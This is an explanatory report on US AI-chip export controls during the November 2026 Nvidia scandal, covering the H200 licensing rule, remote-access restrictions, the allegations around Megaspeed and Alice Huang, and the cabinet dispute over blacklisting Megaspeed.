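# The Trump administration's position on chip export controls during the Nvidia scandal and Trump's November 2026 trip to China

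## US chip export controls and the Nvidia scandal of November 2026

US export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain places, users or uses. Since 2022 they have covered the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), a market that the Californian company Nvidia leads. In November 2026 the controls became part of a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after press reports of affairs with an Nvidia employee and with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him eleven days later. During those eleven days, President Donald Trump's administration issued a new chip rule, its members argued in public over who had let chips reach China, and Trump flew to Shenzhen to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

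### The controls and how they work

The first major US chip controls date to 2022, and their stated aim was to limit Beijing's access to computing technology with possible military uses (Mollman, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, 2026). The processors that train a chatbot can also simulate weapons or sift surveillance data, and a seller cannot tell from an order which use the buyer intends. The controls also have a broader aim of keeping China from catching up in AI at all.

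Huang has argued for years that the controls work against that broader aim. According to Al Jazeera's *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* (2026), he contends that wider use of American technology helps Washington keep its lead. Supporters of the controls reply that selling computing power to a rival strengthens the rival, whoever made the chip. Much of the disagreement is about how soon Chinese chipmakers could fill the gap. If they could do it quickly, the controls would mainly reduce Nvidia's sales; if not, the controls would limit China's computing power.

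The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The exporter gives these details in an application. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The requirement also applies to resale abroad, so a company in Singapore that wants to resell a controlled American chip to China needs permission just as a company in California does.

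Whether BIS grants a licence depends largely on the standard it applies to the application. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses the licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits. The government can therefore change what reaches China by moving a chip from one standard to the other, without removing it from the controlled list. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies and people to whom nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence, which it usually refuses. Officials and journalists call adding a company to this list "blacklisting".

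The rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips to control. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Halving the bit length makes the numbers less precise but roughly doubles the chip's speed, so TPP stays about the same whichever speed the maker advertises.

Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China under licence, but may not sell its newer, more advanced Blackwell chips there. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 that BIS adopted in 2023. The B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, a little more than twice that of the H200.

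### Three routes to computing power

A Chinese company that wants the computing power of restricted chips can get it by licensed purchase, by diversion or by remote access.

In a licensed purchase, the seller applies to BIS, BIS approves, and the chips go openly to a named buyer in China. Trump opened this route for the H200 in December 2025, on terms that give the US government 25 per cent of the proceeds.

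Diversion is the movement of lawfully exported chips to a buyer or country that the licence or rules do not allow. Typically, a firm in a third country buys the chips legally and somebody then ships them on. Diversion breaks US law, and estimates of its scale are always uncertain because the people who do it hide it.

Remote access means renting the computing power of chips in a data centre elsewhere. An engineer in Hangzhou can send a job to a data centre in Malaysia and receive the results. No chip enters China, so a rule about shipping chips to China does not cover this. BIS wrote its November rule to close this gap. The practice was not secret. Carsten Holz, who studies China's economy at a university in Hong Kong, told Al Jazeera that the use of Nvidia chips in Singapore to serve mainland customers was "not new information".

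Megaspeed, the Singapore-based computing company and Nvidia customer at the centre of the scandal, faces questions about both diversion and remote access. According to The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), some of the advanced Nvidia chips it acquired went to data centres in South-east Asia that served Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, while investigators suspect that smugglers took others into China. Before November 2026, renting computing power to Chinese customers was generally legal, but smuggling chips was not.

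Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) cites Singapore corporate records in which Megaspeed's assets rise roughly 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue rises from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024. This growth explains why the company drew attention, but it doesn't show where its chips ended up. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports to China. After Huang's resignation, it said it was cooperating with BIS and had hired a US law firm to oversee a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Singapore is also investigating.

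### The officials involved

Trump makes the final decisions on chip policy, but several people under him help shape it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick heads the department that contains BIS. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent fell out over the blacklisting of Megaspeed. Kevin Hassett directs the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

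### The allegation against Alice Huang

Alice Huang, who also goes by Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and a former top executive of Megaspeed. She is not related to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed says she left the company on August 30, 2025.

US officials and others who spoke anonymously to reporters claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence. According to the newspaper's first account, quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), American officials had concluded that she was an intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing, and surveillance of her had revealed a close relationship with Huang. Sources for a later New York Times report described contacts between Alice Huang and an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026. They also said that her business partner, Kang Wei,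 had worked with the same agency. Mollman relays the newspaper's account that the alleged operation sought information about American AI chips and possibly a way to push Nvidia towards greater Chinese access to them.

These detailed claims come from several people with knowledge of the intelligence reports, who withheld their names because the material is classified. For the same reason, nobody outside the government can check it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is looking into the affair. Boak, Kim and Huamani (2026) point out in *Trump says FBI is looking at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's affair* that counterintelligence inquiries of this kind can take years and do not always end in criminal charges.

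China denies the allegation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "unsubstantiated" and a smear on November 9. Three days later a colleague, Mao Ning, linked the denial to the chip controls by accusing Washington of inventing spy stories as a pretext for a "technological blockade". Alice Huang and Kang did not respond when the newspaper asked for comment on November 22.

In an open letter, Huang admitted an affair, apologised to his wife and to the company, and promised to cooperate fully with the investigation. After speaking to him on November 9, Trump told reporters that Huang had "absolutely no idea that the person in question was a spy". Trump's remark about Huang's knowledge does not establish whether she was a spy. Mollman noted that, as of that day, Huang had not publicly named Alice Huang as the woman, although he had reportedly acknowledged to Nvidia's board that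 he had been intimate with a business executive whom US intelligence had linked to Beijing. The two were acquainted. Reuters' *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026) includes a television image of Alice Huang at a dinner he hosted in Taipei in May 2025.

On November 8, the day it announced an investigation, Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. The statement reflects what the board knew at the outset and is not a finding of the investigation. Mollman cautions that no public evidence shows Huang knowingly acting for China, and that the sequence of events does not establish that Alice Huang influenced his views on export policy.

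The suspicion of smuggling could be correct even if the suspicion of spying is wrong, and vice versa. Megaspeed's chips could have reached China without any intelligence operation, and Alice Huang could have reported to Beijing without any chip leaving the location specified in the licence.

### Chronology

- **October 29.** The first press report appeared, with the claim that US officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Nvidia replied that his contacts with her were "not unusual or unexpected" for a chief executive and a customer.
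- **November 8–9.** Nvidia announced an independent investigation on November 8. By the next day Huang had acknowledged an affair, and Trump told reporters that the FBI was looking into the matter.
- **November 12.** Huang resigned, a day after a report of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.
- **November 16.** BIS filed its rule on remote access for public inspection, having announced it in a press release dated November 15, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients.
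- **November 18.** Trump was in Shenzhen from this day for the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. It was his second trip to China of the year, as Shivaram (2026) noted in *Trump heads to Asia to meet with Xi and Putin*.
- **November 23.** Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Only days before, its chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, as Nolan (2026) recalled in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.
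- **November 29.** Hassett made a conditional pledge of tighter controls in an interview on CNN.
- **December 1.** Huang answered questions under oath from the leaders of two House committees, Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The session took place behind closed doors and lasted nearly 12 hours.
- **December 3.** Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

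In announcing the board's November 23 reversal, Nvidia said that the board had received input from "senior levels" of the US government and was confident, on that basis, that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The company did not name the officials or describe their advice. The board's own investigation continues, and Nvidia has formed a separate committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance.

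Huang told the House committees less about Megaspeed than they wanted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, lists basic facts that he said he did not know or recall, including how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to the company and why it had stopped selling them. The summary is a political document published the same evening, but the transcript released on December 4 supports its general complaint. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) takes its title from that transcript.

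### Which way was policy moving?

Before the Shenzhen trip, outside observers mostly expected continuity. Gabriel Wildau of the advisory firm Teneo told Al Jazeera that he saw no sign that Trump meant to upset the thaw with Beijing, though he warned of pressure from Congress and from hawks inside the administration. Holz doubted that Trump had "a coherent China policy". Steve Okun, a geopolitical analyst in Singapore, thought the Commerce Department might eventually require licences for advanced chips bound for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and expected the pressure to build in 2027. BIS filed a rule with that requirement four days after the article appeared.

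Okun's forecast was reasonable given what Trump had been saying, which suggests that the president's remarks were a poor guide to what his agencies were about to do. A licence, an Entity List entry or a published rule changes what a company may lawfully do, but a remark at a summit or a pledge on television has no legal effect until an official acts on it. Within a year, the administration had allowed H200 sales to China, continued to block Blackwell sales there and restricted the renting of chips abroad, which makes it hard to say whether it was loosening, maintaining or tightening its controls overall.

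## Licensed sales of H200 chips to China

The H200 sales were the administration's clearest loosening of chip export controls. Trump announced them on December 8, 2025. The decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same terms, including the government's 25 per cent fee, applied to the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, according to the legal publishing site JD Supra.

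The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, with a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Companies still needed a licence, but BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

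### What the January rule requires

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor exchanges data with its memory chips, and a processor that has to wait for data cannot run at full speed. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, while the B200 exceeds both. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which discourages companies from designing new chips that fall just below the limits.

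Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for H200s shipped to China from a third country or to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia.

The rule caps exports of each chip to China and Macau at half the amount its maker has shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The rule's introduction states the cap in units and the regulation itself states it in TPP, but for a single model with fixed specifications the limit is the same. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

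Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. Testing could catch a mislabelled or altered chip, but it can't show where the chip goes afterwards.

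To control that, BIS relies largely on information from the buyer. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS also limits the sharing of model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned, if the model was trained on the chips. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, but many of them concern a data centre in China that the exporter does not run.

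The 25 per cent comes from a tariff that Trump introduced alongside the rule, with the same performance thresholds, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The rule itself gives the government no share of the revenue. The manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the tariff and then export them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration taxes the chips when they enter the country.

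### One application from filing to shipment

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to an internet company in Shenzhen. It collects the buyer's security and screening details, adds its own sales and supply figures, and files the application through BIS's online system. BIS and the other departments review a complete application on its merits. If a certification is missing and Nvidia does not commit to supplying it before export, BIS goes back to presuming denial.

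Once it has the licence, Nvidia imports the finished chips from Taiwan and pays the tariff. The laboratory tests its sample and issues a certificate, which Nvidia must submit to BIS before it exports the chips.

The buyer also needs separate approval for each purchase from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A US licence therefore does not guarantee that the buyer can bring the chips into mainland China.

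### What BIS approved

Congress had a confidential list of the H200 applications by July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The public first saw the details on November 19, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them under the Export Control Reform Act, the main law behind the controls. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

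As of May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report. That was about 26 per cent of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had asked to sell.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|
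| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

The Pentagon has identified all four named companies, the internet companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu and the electric carmaker BYD, as having ties to the Chinese military. Being on the Pentagon's list does not in itself prevent a chip sale, because the January rule excludes "military end users" as the export regulations define them and does not mention the list. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

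Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the list had received over 30 per cent of the AI chips sent to China. The four allotments add up to about 31 per cent of the chips BIS approved, but the committee's figures do not show how many chips each company received. McGuire mainly argued that the approvals cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious national security review.

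Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that approving about one chip in four showed that officials had a process and were not approving everything. A BIS spokesperson similarly pointed to the extra security requirements in the January rule and to consultation among several agencies. However, a low approval rate is weak evidence of strict review, because companies can request far more chips than they expect to sell.

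There is also some evidence that BIS hurried. Three people with knowledge of the matter claimed that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Mast called two of the companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, suspected "smuggling fronts". He discussed what it would mean "if" BIS had approved sales to them, but did not say that it had. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), The New York Times had already reported that the Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm, to assemble H200 servers. An empty office does not prove smuggling, but customer checks should catch it. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion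 as "low".

### How many chips reached China

BIS's approvals show how many chips Nvidia and AMD were allowed to sell, not how many they sold. As of May 11, the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped", according to a Washington Examiner report cited by Inquisitr. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) adds that this small quantity included chips sent to Hong Kong.

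Larger deliveries began in the summer. By mid-August, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. By early November, several major Chinese internet companies had each received about that many, and around 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The same report mentions small quantities of chips that travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes.

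US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip shipped to a Hong Kong warehouse counts as an export to China even if no mainland company can use it. Based on reported figures, several hundred thousand H200s may have reached Hong Kong, but known deliveries to the mainland were probably in the tens of thousands.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion. Nvidia therefore cannot have recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales that quarter. It may still have owned many of them, since the Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

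### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On November 17, five days after Huang resigned, Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. Nvidia's sales forecast included no further shipments. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The company later confirmed that it had stopped shipping even though it still had US approval.

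The most likely commercial reason is that Beijing was restricting imports. It had not approved large-scale shipments to the mainland, and it wanted Chinese companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models after training. Beijing wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. With so many chips already held in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

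The scandal may also have contributed to the halt. On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, explained that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". This suggests that the board was concerned about political pressure, but it doesn't show that pressure caused the halt. Kress made the announcement on a quarterly earnings call, so the shipments could have stopped some time earlier.

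### The arguments for and against selling

The main argument for the sales is that they keep China dependent on American technology. Companies that build AI models on Nvidia chips write their software for those chips, and would have to rewrite and retest much of it to switch to a Chinese supplier. Every sale also brings Nvidia money for research and takes a customer away from a Chinese competitor. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In an April interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Trump also argued that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License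 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Beijing can refuse to become dependent, however. On the day BIS released the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that even David Sacks, the White House adviser who opposed a bill to limit chip exports, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. By August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argued that the chips had come too late because Chinese-made ones already dominated the market.

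Prices suggest that James went too far. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Chinese companies clearly still wanted Nvidia's products, although their government was trying to reduce their reliance on them.

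Opponents of the sales worry about military use and about losing the American lead in AI. At a House hearing in January, Mast warned that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes. These two views are consistent, because each imported chip helps China more if a shortage is holding it back.

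Members of both parties share this worry. A week after the hearing, Mast's committee voted 42–2 to advance his bill to require licences for certain chip exports, according to Roll Call (2026). Senior Democrats had also demanded records of the planned sales because of the chips' potential military uses, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks. After a classified briefing in April, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that export controls had strengthened the American advantage, though outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind that claim.

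Defenders of the policy reply that the H200 is an older chip and that the rule caps the number sold and bars military buyers. Rasgon called the shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That fairly describes the deliveries, but many more chips were approved. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would match that of about 386,000 B200s. The ban on military buyers is also hard to enforce, because a model that a company trains for commercial use may later be useful to an army.

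Both arguments apply only if China receives a large number of chips. The known deliveries to the mainland by November were too small to create much dependence on Nvidia or to add greatly to China's military power.

### Bessent's statement of November 20

The day after the committee released its figures, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed". He had just returned from Asia with Trump. The Associated Press took him to mean that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

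Bessent was therefore defending both the January rule on licensed sales and the new rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. He said nothing to loosen the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. He was satisfied with the existing limits, whereas Hassett made a conditional pledge nine days later to tighten them.

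His remark also left Nvidia free, in principle, to resume H200 shipments under its existing licences. It was a judgement about only the rules. Bessent was far less satisfied with the Commerce Department's enforcement of them, and he publicly accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips out of China.

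## The cabinet dispute over blacklisting Megaspeed

Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had kept Megaspeed off the Entity List for months while other departments wanted it listed. BIS listed the company ten days later, on November 23, 2026. Commerce denies a report that Bessent had already confronted Lutnick about the matter in private, and Lutnick was still commerce secretary in early December. Blame for the delay depends partly on how the list works, because Commerce runs the process but does not decide alone.

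### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee makes every change to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the regulation that sets out the committee's procedure, lists the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy as members, along with the Treasury "where appropriate". Commerce chairs the committee. CustomsMobile's online copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* shows the same membership and voting rules in August 2026.

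Any member agency can propose a company by writing to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the others. The committee must then vote within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote and removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal but not an addition.

An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the president. A case also moves up a level if the members fail to reach a majority by the deadline. Under Executive Order 12981, which governs both bodies, the commerce secretary chairs the board, so Lutnick would have presided over the second stage of any appeal about Megaspeed.

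Once a decision is final, the chair sends it to BIS, which drafts the amendment to the list and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. The other agencies do not review the amendment again, even if some voted against the decision. The committee can also decide to notify a party by letter instead of changing the public list.

### How the Megaspeed case moved to the Justice Department

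Commerce was investigating Megaspeed well before the cabinet argued about it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), dated November 17, gives a chronology. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement visited Megaspeed to check how it was using its chips, and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

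Press reports describe a less routine handover. According to a Taiwanese summary, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed the case to Justice after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and told them senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. A second Taiwanese account, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), dates the contact to August 2025 and names the lawyer as Tim Teter and the senior official he mentioned as Kessler, the head of BIS. Commerce officials replied that senior officials had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the investigation.

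EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported a more innocent explanation, that Commerce paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to. These accounts could all be partly true. Prosecutors often ask a regulator to hold off once they take over a case, and they might have done so here because a company lawyer's contact with investigators had complicated the case.

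The joint statement confirms that the case moved to Justice, but Nvidia's part in the move remains an allegation. The statement gives no date for the handover and does not mention Teter. The two departments issued it partly to correct "inaccurate information" in the press, but they did not identify the reports they considered wrong.

### The reported Situation Room confrontation

Unnamed sources told Axios that White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick and his advisers to act against Megaspeed in the autumn of 2025 (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, November 11, 2026). The sources claim that Lutnick's side refused. When other agencies raised the company at meetings of deputies, Kessler reportedly said the decision was Lutnick's. In May 2026 Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, sent a memo about Megaspeed to Lutnick and other officials.

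The same sources accuse Lutnick of spending a year "undoing" other officials' efforts to hold the company accountable because he worried that action would escalate the trade war with China. If they are right, he delayed for policy reasons rather than through neglect.

The confrontation supposedly took place in the White House Situation Room on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick replied that he did not know and would look into it. One source dismissed that answer, saying Lutnick had been resisting action since he received Rubio's memo.

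Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, said the account "is false" and that the two secretaries "had no such conversation". Axios could not immediately reach the Treasury for comment.

The denial is specific and comes from a named official, while the account of Bessent's question comes from a source "briefed on the meeting", who may not have been in the room. The two men both wanted to be treasury secretary after the 2024 election and later clashed over trade, so allies of either one might have reason to slant the story. Bessent's exact words are therefore doubtful, but he soon made the underlying complaint in public.

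### Bessent's interview of November 13

The morning after Huang resigned, Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Office of the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said, using a Washington term for the agency that drafts a document. He told the interviewer to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

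Bessent did not deny that he and Lutnick were at odds (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce did not immediately respond to Lotz's request for comment. The Financial Times had already reported that Commerce was delaying the listing despite pressure from several agencies. This supports Bessent's account, although the newspaper may have relied on some of the same officials.

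Bessent also said that day that he was frustrated because Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). But eleven months earlier, Trump had allowed sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. Taken literally, Bessent's remark described a stricter policy than the one BIS was applying, though he may have meant processing power alone or misspoken.

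### Could the other agencies have forced a listing?

The regulation gives the Commerce Department one vote, the chair and the job of drafting, but no veto. In *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*, however, Mollman (2026) understood Bessent to mean that the department had the final say.

However, not all four agencies Bessent named could vote. State and Defense are full members of the committee, but the trade representative is not a member. The Treasury takes part only "where appropriate", and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention it when describing the committee in its FAQ for exporters.

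If the Treasury had a vote, the Treasury, State and Defense had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed even if both Commerce and Energy objected. If it did not, State and Defense had two of the four and needed Energy, whose view Bessent did not mention. A two–two tie would have sent the proposal to the appeal bodies and, if neither produced a majority, to Trump.

Commerce did have ways to slow the process. The 30 days for a vote start only when the chair circulates the proposal, and the regulation sets no deadline for the chair to do so. It also sets no deadline for BIS to publish the amendment after the vote, so an agency that wins the vote still has to wait for Commerce to write the rule.

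It is unclear whether the agencies ever formally proposed a listing or voted on one. Bessent said that they were "in favor" of it, and the Axios report describes officials who warned Commerce and pressed it to act, but neither account mentions a formal proposal or a vote. Bessent's criticism is fair if State or Defense submitted a proposal and Commerce stalled it. If nobody submitted one, the other departments share the blame, since they had a procedure for overruling Lutnick and did not use it.

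The officials who favored blacklisting Megaspeed may have had a political reason not to appeal. Appeals end with the president, so pressing one against Commerce could have forced Trump to choose between blacklisting the company and protecting his improved relations with Beijing. Rubio and Bessent could also have taken the matter to him directly, without the committee. Neither the regulation nor the press reports explain why months of agreement among senior officials produced no decision.

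### A wider freeze on blacklisting

Megaspeed was one of many companies that the government left off the list. According to Reuters reports cited by Mollman, the United States had added no companies since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had also reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had identified as possible security risks, including DeepSeek and the Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT. The stated reason was concern about tensions with Beijing.

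A related rule was also on hold. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to certain affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. The extension took effect on November 9, 2026, four days after the reported confrontation.

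The freeze makes it less likely that Lutnick alone was responsible. If he had blocked one listing for private reasons, he would not have needed to stop all of them, and it is hard to believe that the White House failed to notice a gap of more than a year. He was probably carrying out a general policy of not provoking China, whether or not Trump explicitly ordered him to. This partly defends Lutnick, although his department did not make this argument in its replies to the press.

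The argument is weaker for Megaspeed than for DeepSeek, because listing Megaspeed would have been easier to present as ordinary enforcement. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, and Commerce had suspected it of diverting chips since 2024, while DeepSeek is one of China's best-known AI companies.

### Lutnick under pressure

On November 12 Reuters, citing two people familiar with the situation, reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to remove Lutnick. Before publication, a White House official told Reuters that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary". Both accounts could be true, because aides can discuss a dismissal that the president has not decided on.

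Some of the criticism of Lutnick came from fellow Republicans. John Kennedy wanted him to explain publicly why he had chosen to sell advanced chips. Bill Huizenga, a congressman from Michigan, told Politico that Lutnick had not been "very responsive" to Congress and that BIS had been slow to give briefings. Mast defended him, but also called for an investigation into how Commerce approves chip exports. The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons asked the administration to preserve its records on Nvidia's exports. Warren is due to take over the Senate Banking Committee in January, when her party takes control of Congress.

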